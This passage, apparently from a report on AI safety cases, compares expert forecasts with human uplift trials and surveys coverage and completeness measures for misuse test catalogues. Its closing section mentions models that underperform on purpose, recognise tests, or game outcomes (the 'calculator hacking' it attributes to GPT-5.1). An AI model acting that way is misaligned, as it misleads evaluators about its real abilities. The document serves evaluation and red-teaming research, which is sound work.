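| | Expert judgement | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $10,000 for SaferAI's panel on one ransomware scenario | $1.9 million |
| Speed | Two to four months | Eight weeks in the laboratory, and over a year's work for a team of four |
| Reach | Any event that the experts can imagine, including unprecedented ones | Tasks that are safe to run with willing participants |
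| Main biases | Shared assumptions, and vivid or familiar examples | Artificial conditions, unskilled use of the model, too few participants |
| Shelf life | Experts can give estimates for future models, but may misjudge them | The uplift estimate ages with the models, while the baseline lasts longer |

The trial looks less expensive when compared with written benchmarks. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. It considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes running trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model.

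The strongest argument for expert forecasts is that they can cover events that are hard or impossible to study in trials. Nobody can run a trial of an epidemic, and METR expects trials of expert teams working on new weapons to be much harder than trials of novices. But researchers have no outcomes against which to check experts' estimates of such events, so errors like those in the forecasts above could persist for years.

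The baseline is the part of a trial that stays useful longest. Before this trial, specialists disagreed widely about how many novices would succeed with only the internet. The trial found that 6.6 per cent did, and this figure will remain useful for comparison until internet resources or novices change.

### When experts and a trial disagree

Suppose a developer wants to release a 2026 model and cites the trial as evidence that language models do not help novices in the laboratory. But in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue that a lack of such experience is a weak barrier to misuse. A reviewer who averaged the two positions would be combining a measurement of older models with an opinion about people.

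It is more useful to know why the novices failed, which a pass or fail result cannot show. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tests of agents in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, and recommend reading the record of what the agent did.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks, focusing on one task that began with a planning decision requiring no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having made the right choice, of whom 12 (21 per cent) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual work may have been as high as 41 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues blame wrong advice from the models for part of the failure, and report that 2026 models no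 longer make several of these mistakes. SecureBio, which did the analysis with the research institute RAND, also developed the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has some stake in showing that knowledge matters.

The reviewer can then make a rough calculation:

1. Sixty people with models got as far as requesting materials for this task. If a newer model gave all of them a workable plan and 41 per cent still succeeded, about 25 would complete the task instead of 12.
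2. If the number who complete all three core tasks rose in the same proportion, it would go from 4 to about 8 of 77, or roughly 11 per cent.
3. Parry and colleagues asked their panel how various trial results would change the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of people with models succeeded, and 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did. A straight line between these points gives about 0.4 per cent for 11 per cent.

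The argument starts from the trial result, uses the transcripts to adjust it for newer models, and relies on experts to link it to a harm that nobody can stage. Each step can be challenged. People who planned well may also have had better manual skills, in which case 41 per cent is too high for the rest. The 11 per cent figure would be too low if newer models also help with the other tasks.

The panel's median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026 was 7 per cent, but the panel made it before the notebook analysis existed. The reviewer should show the panel the analysis and ask again, then treat the gap between 7 and 11 per cent as a reason to run the repeat. Whether the developer can go ahead with the release in the meantime depends partly on whether it can reverse it. METR considers it tolerable to wait for the next trial when a company can still tighten a model's safeguards and misuse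 in the interval is unlikely. A company that publishes the weights cannot tighten the safeguards afterwards, so it would need the new trial first.

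## Measuring how much of the known range the catalogue covers

To measure how much of the known danger the catalogue includes, a developer needs a denominator, which is a finite list of the situations the catalogue should represent. Expert panels and human trials help the developer judge what a test result means, but they do not measure this coverage.

### Choosing what to count

Kilometres driven and numbers of prompts have no upper limit, so neither can be turned into a percentage of the known range covered. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) write in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that a large number of test miles can be deceptive, because each further mile on the same quiet motorway adds less information.

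Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed measuring situation coverage, the share of possible situations that the tests include when those situations are divided up in some stated way. They were concerned with robots whose software might have rules for dry, wet and icy roads but none for snow. Testers could run every line of that software without ever trying snow.

Alexander and colleagues want a coverage measure that testers can calculate as a percentage for any set of tests and can raise to 100 per cent in practice. Testers can't calculate the share of faults found because nobody knows the total number of faults. They can't test all possible road maps because there are far too many.

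Their example uses a simplified map in which roads can meet a junction only from the north, south, east and west, which gives 15 junction shapes. It also includes four kinds of road user: car, bicycle, lorry and pedestrian. Requiring the tests to include each shape and each road user at least once gives 19 items to cover. Requiring each road user at each shape gives 60 combinations. Suppose a developer tests a car at all 15 shapes, and a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian separately at one crossroads. These 18 tests cover all 19 items but only 18 of the 60 combinations, so coverage is 100 per cent under the first requirement and 30 per cent under the second.

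Ticking a box after one test assumes that the system would do equally well or badly in every other situation in that box. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis and say that a developer needs grounds for it, such as experience of what has caused trouble in similar systems. The hypothesis can easily be false. For example, a car might misjudge a lorry only when the lorry turns across its path, and the 60 boxes don't specify who is turning. Requiring several different tests in each box would partly address this problem.

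Measured coverage also depends on whether the developer checks what a scenario contains or what happened when it ran. A map may contain both a lorry and a T-junction although the car never meets the lorry there, so Alexander and colleagues prefer to check what happened during the run. This is especially important for AI agents. If an agent must find an employee's address before it can write a phishing email, and never finds it, the exercise has not tested the agent's ability to phish.

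### Tags and moments on German motorways

De Gelder and colleagues developed coverage measures for recorded traffic. They sort scenarios into categories, such as a car cutting in ahead, and add tags for details, such as the presence of a truck. Their tag-based coverage measures whether each tag occurs often enough in each category:

Coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × *T* × *K*)

- *L* is a tag and *C* is a category.
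- *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* that have tag *L*.
- *n* is the number of examples that the developer requires of each tag in each category.
- min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) is the smaller of the two numbers, so examples beyond the required *n* earn no credit.
- Σ means adding up the results for every pairing of a tag with a category.
- *T* is the number of tags and *K* is the number of categories, so *n* × *T* × *K* is the total number of examples required.

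Suppose a hacking catalogue has two categories (phishing and malware) and two tags (the user claims to be a security tester; the user spreads the request over several messages). The developer requires ten examples of each category-tag pairing, 40 in all, and has 50, 12, 10 and 3 examples of the four pairings. The formula counts at most ten examples per pairing, so coverage is (10 + 10 + 10 + 3) / 40, or 82.5 per cent. The 40 surplus examples of the first pairing do not make up for the seven missing from the last.

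For the German motorway recordings, de Gelder and colleagues used 10 categories and 18 tags, giving 180 pairings. Every tag occurred at least 10 times in every category, so coverage was 100 per cent for *n* = 10. Nine pairings had fewer than 100 examples, and the published counts give a coverage of about 96.6 per cent for *n* = 100. The rarest pairing, with 12 examples, was a car changing lanes in front of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moved to the right.

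The team also calculated time-based coverage, the share of recorded moments that fall within at least one scenario, which was only about 75 per cent. In the remaining quarter of the recordings, either no other vehicle was near or none was doing anything that matched a category. The two figures are compatible because the tag-based one shows that the chosen labels are well filled, while the time-based one shows how much of the recorded driving the categories describe.

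A language model's developer could calculate both measures. The time-based one would be the share of logged conversations that fit at least one category in the catalogue. Even if both reached 100 per cent, the logs and labels could still omit a whole kind of danger.

### How the figure can be inflated

De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the car under study), would raise time-based coverage from 75 to 100 per cent. The recordings would be the same, and the new category would add no information about the missing quarter. Very broad categories, such as "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway", have the same effect. A category called "other requests" would have it in a language model catalogue.

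De Gelder and colleagues also calculated a finer measure that can expose this, the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. A category defined by the absence of a vehicle cannot raise that share. The share reached 100 per cent only for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead, and it fell substantially when the team included neighbouring lanes. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be the share of its tools and permissions that matter in at least one scenario. An "other requests" category would not raise this share unless somebody wrote scenarios that used the neglected tools.

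Labelling errors can inflate coverage too, because a scenario with the wrong label fills a box that should be empty. Developers increasingly automate the labelling. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, had people label a small set of driving scenes, trained a vision-language model on those labels to produce many more, and then trained a small model to imitate the results. They acknowledge that the small model's accuracy depends on the labels it learned from. If a labelling model labels every email-writing task "phishing", the catalogue will appear to cover phishing. Having people check a random sample from each box would catch this. The boxes with the fewest examples deserve the most checking, because one wrong label can make them appear covered.

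A developer can also combine coverage and success in one score. Zhao and colleagues suggest dividing the number of tests the system has passed by the number its operating domain requires. A score of 80 per cent could then mean that the developer ran every required test and the system failed a fifth of them, or that the developer ran four-fifths of the tests and the system passed them all. A safety case is clearer if it reports separately how many boxes the tests filled and what the results were.

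### Covering every pair

Tag-based coverage pairs each tag with each category but does not measure whether two tags occur together. Checking every combination takes a lot of work, because *n* independent yes-or-no features produce 2ⁿ classes of scenario, as Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) note in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*. With three features (turning or not, oncoming traffic or not, a pedestrian or not), one recorded scene covers one class of eight, or 12.5 per cent. Twenty features would give over a million classes. Schallau and colleagues arrange the features in a tree that excludes impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a single-lane road, and their software can list the possible combinations that are still missing. That list is more useful to a developer than the percentage because it shows which tests to write next.

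Combinatorial testing needs fewer tests because it covers combinations of only a few factors at a time. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a covering array as a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any *t* factors. Pairwise coverage is the case where *t* = 2.

A catalogue for a language model might have three kinds of attacker, four means and three targets, which gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations. These include 12 pairs of attacker and means, 9 of attacker and target, and 12 of means and target, for a total of 33 pairs. Twelve scenarios can cover every pair. Each cell in the table is one scenario and shows its attacker.

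| Means | Water company | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Novice | Criminal group | State |
| Phishing | Criminal group | State | Novice |
| Malware | State | Novice | Criminal group |
| Compromised supplier | Novice | Criminal group | State |

Every row and every column contains all three attackers, and every means is paired with every target, so the catalogue has 100 per cent pairwise coverage. This requires at least 12 scenarios, because each scenario includes only one of the 12 pairs of means and target. However, the catalogue includes only 12 of the 36 possible combinations of attacker, means and target, or a third. A developer who reports "full coverage" without specifying that it refers to pairs makes the catalogue seem more complete than it is.

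Researchers already build safety tests for language models this way. *ASTRAL* (2025) combines safety categories, writing styles and persuasion techniques in a matrix and generates a fixed number of prompts for each selected combination. The combinations can also be selected pairwise. *STELLAR* (2026) uses more features, too many for a full matrix, and compares its search method with tests based on combinations of four features.

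### When a danger needs three factors

Pairwise coverage is enough if each failure depends on only one or two factors. Suppose a model gives effective help with phishing against water companies, whoever the attacker is. The table pairs phishing with water companies, so the danger will appear in the results.

But suppose the danger arises only when a novice uses phishing against a water company. The criminal group already writes good phishing emails, so the model gives it no uplift. The bank filters its email well, so the novice fails there even with the model's help. The model cannot find software flaws or compromise a supplier, so those two attacks on the water company fail too. Every scenario in the table that shares two factors with the dangerous combination gives a reassuring result, but the dangerous combination is one of the 24 that nobody tested.

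With only 36 combinations, the developer should test them all. Pairwise coverage becomes valuable when there are many factors. Ten factors with four values each give over a million combinations but only 720 pairs, which a few dozen scenarios can cover. A developer can then add three-way coverage where there is reason to expect three factors to act together. A fault tree is a good place to look for such reasons, since a minimal cut set may contain three conditions.

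Covering a pair also does not guarantee that the failure shows up. If a model gives dangerous help in one attempt out of ten, a single run of the right scenario will miss it 90 per cent of the time. It takes 22 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 10 per cent.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much pairwise testing misses in practice. They took questions about photographs and altered the photographs in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and the wording in 20 ways, such as by adding typing errors. They then tested models on all 400 combinations for each question. With the full set of results, they could work out which failures any smaller test suite would have missed.

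Two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models answered many questions correctly under each of the 40 single alterations, but failed between 26 and 29 per cent of those questions under at least one combination of alterations. They failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests, so an average score would barely reflect these failures.

Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of each alteration as four factors, for which 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of values. Pairwise suites of that size found 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. With the same number of tests, starting with the strongest alterations found 65 to 68 per cent, and ordering tests by where other models had failed found about 80 per cent. A pairwise suite is sensible when nobody knows where failures are likely, but ordering tests by past failures is better when that information exists. The questions were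 harmless and the models fairly small, so the percentages may not carry over to dangerous requests. A new model may also fail where older ones did not, so some pairwise tests are worth keeping.

### Weighting by exposure and severity

A plain percentage counts every box equally. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard definition of risk in car safety, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A developer can weight each box similarly, multiplying exposure (how often the situation arises) by severity (how bad a failure would be). Weighted coverage is the total weight of the filled boxes divided by the total weight of all boxes.

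Here is an invented example for a catalogue that covers phishing and malware but not the other two means.

| Means | In the catalogue | Exposure | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Yes | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Malware | Yes | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| Software flaw | No | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Compromised supplier | No | 5 | 20 | 100 |

Without weights, coverage is 50 per cent. Weighted by exposure alone, it is 85 per cent. Weighted by exposure and severity, it is 110 out of 260, or 42 per cent. A developer that sets the weights after seeing the gaps can therefore pick those that give the figure it prefers, so it should set them beforehand and publish the unweighted figure as well.

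Exposure is a poor weight for deliberate misuse because attackers look for gaps. *RACC* (2026), which proposes coverage measures for language model safety tests, notes that complex attacks often exploit uncommon combinations. A misuse catalogue should weight these combinations by severity and by how easily an attacker could reach them, even if nobody has used them yet.

Estimates of exposure can also be wrong for accidents. Alexander and colleagues suggest leaving a margin. If the safety target is a probability of one in a million, the developer might leave out only situations that it estimates at one in 100 million. Yildiz and colleagues avoid exposure estimates by measuring coverage against a list that contains only dangerous interactions. The list has 95 kinds of conflict, such as turning across another car's path, and comes from a large American study of everyday driving. Hours of uneventful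 lane-keeping therefore don't increase coverage. Incident records could supply a similar list for AI agents.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

All of these measures describe the tests, but a developer wants to know about failures, and the evidence that raising coverage reveals more failures is weak.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted seven faults in the software of a simulated car. They divided situations into 216 boxes according to three distances, such as the distance from the car's starting point to its destination. They then compared running every randomly generated road map with running only the maps that filled a new box. With the same computing time, the selective method filled about 80 per cent of the boxes and running every map filled about 36 per cent, but both methods found all seven faults. In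 a further experiment, where coverage ranged from 38 to 68 per cent, differences in coverage explained only about 17 per cent of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

The faults were easy to find, which limits what the result can show. The car also crashed or broke a rule in about a third of runs with no planted fault, so some of the apparent discoveries were false. Coverage did help find the two faults that occurred only during overtaking, which appeared in 16 percentage points more of the coverage-guided runs. Hawkins and Alexander expected a larger benefit with more mature software and subtler faults.

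Later work has not confirmed this. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a more realistic simulation of road junctions, in which random tests produced more failures than coverage-guided ones. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that those faults had also been too easy, so they repeated the experiment with subtler ones. Random testing still did better. However, both studies counted failures, and a method can score well on that measure by hitting the same fault repeatedly. A safety case needs the number of different faults, and coverage-guided tests might do better on that.

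Other researchers measured coverage against the system's internal parts. A neural network consists of many computing units called neurons, and a test activates a neuron if it raises the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure and presented it as a much better guide to thoroughness than the share of program code that the tests run. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 58 and 84 per cent of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to show how much remained untested.

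Researchers refined neuron coverage in many ways, but it soon met criticism, including a 2019 paper titled *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Most of this work used image networks, but *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of the measure on five language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than inputs with harmless noise. The measures seem to have responded mainly to how new an input was, whether or not the model made a mistake. They usually tracked the variety of a test suite, in 26 of 33 comparisons on one definition of variety and 30 of 33 on another. Neuron coverage may therefore help a developer notice that a catalogue is repetitive, but it is poor evidence that the catalogue would expose a danger.

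*RACC* measures coverage against only the internal features related to safety and the pairs in which they occur together. This is more promising than counting every neuron, but somebody has to choose the sample that its groups of safety scenarios come from, so it still needs a good list.

In practice, a coverage figure is useful for finding empty boxes. It supports the safety claim directly only if filling the boxes makes failures more likely to appear. A developer can test this on a model with planted faults by running the coverage-guided catalogue and a random selection of scenarios of the same size, then counting how many different faults each one finds. If the random selection finds as many, the developer should not present a high coverage percentage as evidence of safety.

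## Estimating what the catalogue leaves out

A catalogue can fully cover a list that is itself incomplete. De Gelder and colleagues leave measuring completeness to future work, but other researchers estimate it from records of real use by checking how often new kinds of situation still appear.

### How long a missing kind can stay hidden

Suppose that a kind of situation makes up a share *p* of everything that happens, and that observations are independent of one another. One observation misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* observations all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

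P(seen) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must equal 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.001, *n* is 2,995. A handy approximation is 3/*p*, so a kind that makes up 1 in 100,000 situations takes about 300,000 observations. (Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same sum to work out how many clean test results a claim about a failure rate needs.)

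If a developer sorts 3,000 incidents and all of them fit its catalogue, a missing kind that accounts for 1 in 1,000 incidents would probably have shown up. The probability that no such kind exists also depends on how likely a missing kind was before anyone looked, so the developer cannot conclude from the incidents alone that this probability is 95 per cent.

### Collecting every type of traffic scenario

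Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat completeness as a coupon collector's problem. The standard example is a football sticker album, where the collector wants to know how many random stickers it takes to get every player. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort recorded traffic into scenario types and count how often each occurs.
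2. Add a hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen frequency, and scale the others down so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate random draws until every type, including the hypothetical one, has come up at least once. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95 per cent of the simulations.

If the real record is longer than that and contains no type outside the catalogue, the catalogue counts as complete down to the chosen frequency. With a hypothetical type at a frequency of 0.001, the method required 2,991 observations for a catalogue of 15 motorway types and 3,001 for one of 45. Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of types does not seem to matter.

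Niklas Roßberg and colleagues retested the method in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They had a neural network sort three-second scenes from German motorways into 64, 128 or 253 categories, and got these results for 95 per cent confidence:

| Frequency of the hypothetical type | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
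| 0.001 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.0001 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.00001 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

In the top row, the number of categories matters a great deal because the rarest types determine how long the collector has to wait. In the earlier motorway examples, every known type was more common than the hypothetical one, but finer sorting creates known categories that are rarer than it. The network was trained on 9,841 scenes, so a category containing only one of them has a frequency of about 1 in 10,000. It takes about 29,500 draws to be 95 per cent sure of seeing that category again, which is close to the 29,986 in the table. In the bottom row, the hypothetical type is again the rarest, and the number of categories makes almost no difference.

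Roßberg and colleagues say that their result contradicts the earlier finding, but the conflict is small, because more categories raise the number of observations needed only when some of the categories are rare. One of the 2019 examples had 30 types of city traffic, some with frequencies as low as 1 in 10,000, and needed 46,007 observations.

Roßberg and colleagues also warn that their numbers are approximate. Their accuracy target would have required trillions of simulations, and they ran 100,000. The shortfall probably matters little, since the bottom row is within about 1 per cent of the 299,572 that the formula gives. A bigger problem is that they balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common. Drivers mostly stay in lane, so the frequencies don't reflect real driving.

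Most of the 29,986 observations repeat known categories. A developer that only wants to know whether it has missed a category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 needs 2,995 observations, however finely it divides the categories. But if the catalogue already has categories with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, there is little reason to expect the missing ones to be more common than that, so the developer should choose a frequency lower than 1 in 1,000 for the hypothetical category.

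The method also covers only one missing type at a time, and many rare types can add up. Suppose that 1,000 unlisted types each make up 1 in 100,000 situations, or 1 per cent in total. A sample of 30,000 observations is very likely to include any given type that makes up 1 in 10,000 situations, but it would miss about 740 of these rarer ones. Roughly one situation in 135 would then belong to a type not yet seen. The record would still show signs of the gap, because about 222 of the types would have appeared exactly once.

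### The Good-Turing estimate

Dividing those 222 one-off kinds by the 30,000 observations gives 0.74 per cent, which is also the share of situations that the unseen kinds make up. This is the Good-Turing estimate:

Chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If 12 of 1,000 recorded incidents are of kinds seen only once, about 1.2 per cent of future incidents will be of unseen kinds. This estimate comes from removing each incident from the record in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 999. For 12 incidents it does not, so 12 in 1,000 would have been of a new kind to someone who knew only the others. The next incident will be compared with 1,000 incidents instead of 999, so its chance of being of a new kind is nearly the same.

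The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. Marcel Böhme brought it to software testing in *STADS* (2018), treating each kind of program behaviour as a species that testers might discover.

The estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/*n*, but the estimate from a single record can be too high or too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend it for release decisions as a conservative upper bound, but it is unreliable in small samples. In their own simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 user encounters, the estimate was at or above the true value only 53 per cent of the time.

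A safety case needs a limit that holds for the one record the developer has. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that the estimate lies within 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*n*) of the truth with probability at least 1 − γ. For 1,000 incidents and 95 per cent confidence, that margin is 16 percentage points. The developer's estimate is 1.2 per cent, but the formula guarantees only that the true figure is below about 17 per cent. The formula allows for the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller.

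Developers also tend to check the figure after every batch of tests and stop when it looks good, which makes them more likely to stop on a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed an upper limit that stays valid however often anyone checks. Before each session, an imaginary gambler bets that it will not show a new kind of failure, at odds that would be fair if 10 per cent of sessions did. If the 10 per cent figure were right, the gambler would have at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so if that happens, the developer can reject the figure.

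A test of this method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures a language model and a clustering program had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure started at around 15 per cent and fell slowly to below 10 per cent. It took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10 per cent. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, which covers only ordinary coding work where nobody was trying to cause a failure.

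### Four assumptions that general-purpose AI breaks

All these calculations assume independent draws, a stable source, agreed categories and incidents that somebody notices. The table shows how each assumption can fail for a general-purpose model.

| Assumption | Adversaries | New tools | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | One attacker posts a working prompt and hundreds copy it | Many agents fail together because one shared tool returns bad data | Agents that work in groups influence one another |
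| Stable source | Attackers switch to whatever the safeguards miss | Chat logs contain no failures that need a web browser | People ask for things that the old model could not do |
| Agreed categories | An attacker mixes two known methods | One fraud runs through email, a browser and a payment system | The model does something that analysts have no name for |
| Noticed incidents | Successful attackers keep quiet | The failure is one line in a log of thousands | The model's mistakes become too subtle for reviewers |

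**Independence.** Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 incidents came from people copying one posted prompt, and that nobody else used that method. Counting the copies as one event leaves 501 incidents and 13 one-off kinds, so the estimate rises from 1.2 to 2.6 per cent. The original estimate was lower because it counted the same event 500 times.

Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios from the mountains. The motorway recordings behind the 253 categories have similar gaps. In *The ConScenD Dataset*, Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021) compared the recordings with the tests in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The recordings contained no crossing pedestrians or accidents, and hardly any vehicles blocking a lane. Another year of filming ordinary traffic at the same six sites would probably add few of these.

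Li and colleagues can correct for differences between test tasks and real use only if the tester knows how much more or less common each task is in real use. Nobody knows this for attackers, and more data would not settle it, because the frequency of each attack method changes. A method that nobody uses in March may be the most popular one in April, after somebody publishes it. A model's new abilities cause the same problem even without an attacker. No number of conversations with earlier ChatGPT models would have revealed the calculator hacking that began with GPT-5.1.

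The estimate depends on how finely the developer categorises incidents. A developer that files every incident under "misuse" has no kinds that occur only once, so its estimate is zero. If it treats every incident as unique, the estimate is 100 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. It measures the share of a system's operation that falls in states with too few examples. This share rose as 14 activities were divided into 44 states and then 78. With a still finer description, about 95 per cent of operation fell in states with fewer than five examples.

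The developer should therefore define the categories before counting. Li and colleagues suggest calling a failure new if the existing safeguards against known failures would not stop it, a definition that suits a safety argument well. Two phishing emails in different languages then belong in the same category if the same filter catches both.

If a kind of incident occurs in 1 in 1,000 uses but reviewers notice only 1 in 100 cases, it appears in the record once per 100,000 uses. The developer then needs about 300,000 observations instead of 3,000. If reviewers never notice it, no amount of data is enough. Automated graders make this worse when they consistently miss one kind of failure, so Li and colleagues require every true failure to have some chance of a human check. One version of their method cut the human labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to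 8,943.

Public incident databases can cause the opposite error, making the estimate of missing kinds far too high. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that people usually file a software defect once, however many users it affects, so almost every kind looks like a one-off. They recommend using automatic crash reports or similar data that count every encounter.

A low estimate of what is missing is reasonable evidence that the catalogue is nearly complete for accidents, if the model is unchanged and its users are steady, but it is poor evidence about misuse. A high estimate deserves attention for both accidents and misuse if the categories are sensible and the record includes repeats.

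### Comparing lists from independent teams

A developer can also use capture-recapture to estimate the number of missing routes to harm without knowing how often anyone uses them. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Software engineers have used it to estimate the number of faults from the overlap between the faults that independent inspectors find.

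Suppose that two teams separately list ways for a novice to attack a water company with a model's help. Team A lists 30 routes, team B lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. Team B found 18 of team A's 30 routes, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all routes, its 24 are 60 per cent of the total:

Total ≈ (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

The teams have 36 different routes between them, so about four are missing.

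This assumes that the teams work independently and that all routes are about equally easy to think of. When these assumptions fail, the estimate tends to be too low, which is dangerous because the catalogue looks more complete than it is. If the teams had read the same reports of past attacks and shared 22 routes instead of 18, the estimated total would be about 33. They would have found 32 between them, so only one would seem to be missing. Routes that neither team is able to think of don't affect the calculation at all. If the teams have different specialities, the small overlap makes the estimate too high and very unstable.

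Somebody also has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same route. This person should not know which team wrote each description, and should set the matching rule before seeing the lists, because generous matching raises the overlap and makes the catalogue look more complete.

A third team can check the estimate. If the catalogue is missing about four of 40 routes and the third team lists 20, around two of those should be new. If eight are new, the estimate of missing routes was much too low. This check is worth the expense because it can prove the developer wrong. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing routes, not how dangerous they are, and one may be more dangerous than the other three together.

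### Red teaming without a fixed list

Open-ended red teaming gives testers a goal and lets them choose how to reach it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that fixed test suites are useful for comparing models but that a red team should also discover new failures. It scores novelty by how far a finding is from the starting prompts, public benchmarks and known families of attack, and it checks whether the failure can be reproduced. A developer that pays testers only for the number of successful attacks will mostly get variations on the easiest one.

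Automated testers may start repeating themselves as they generate more tests. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) reports no sign of this as its system generated more questions, but that result comes from a single benchmark on cultural classification, and new attacks may run out sooner than new questions about culture.

A developer can apply the Good-Turing estimate to the red team's findings to judge how likely further tests are to reveal new kinds of problem. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how software testers can use this estimate and even extrapolate to the risk that would remain after further tests. But the estimate applies only to the process that generated the tests. A low figure means that the same team, working in the same way, would find little more, possibly because it has run out of ideas. Before stopping, the developer should give a different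 team the same time and see whether it also finds little that is new.

### Making an allowance for the unknown

Some routes will still be missing from the catalogue after this work, so the developer should state an allowance for them and explain where it comes from.

The developer can start by counting the past incidents that its catalogue missed. Suppose it kept a dated copy of last year's catalogue and has since recorded 20 serious incidents, three of them of kinds the catalogue omitted. That is 15 per cent, but with so few incidents the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. If the developer estimates that the modelled routes cause $36 million of damage a year, and incidents of unlisted kinds do as much damage as the others, the total is about $42 million at 15 per cent and $58 million at 38 per cent. A developer that had decided to tolerate at most $50 million would have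 to justify using the lower figure, add safeguards or limit the release.

This gives the allowance a consequence, but it works only for harms that have happened often enough to be counted. Li and colleagues note that sampling cannot put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage. For a catastrophe with no precedent, the allowance is a judgement, and the safety case should record who made it and on what grounds.

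## Checking that a good result reflects how the system behaves in use

Suppose experts have rated the forty hacking exercises as relevant, and a new model solves 3 of them, while apprentices solve 14. This low score may still not reflect how the model behaves in use. The testers may have used the model badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose or recognised the test. The developer may also have kept training the model until the results came out well, or counted successes in a way that hides what the model did.

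### Weak elicitation

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, is weak when testers get less out of the model than users will. The usual sign is that the model fails for reasons that have little to do with its skill. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from published tests of AI agents. In some of these tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10 per cent. They also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles simulated customers' bookings, and found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate by nearly 50 per cent how often agents succeeded on all five attempts at a task.

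When the safety claim is that a model lacks an ability, errors like these favour the developer. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence of effort:

- **Tools.** The testers should have at least what users or attackers will have. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software. The software matters because a company's training can make its model work worse with other people's scaffolds.
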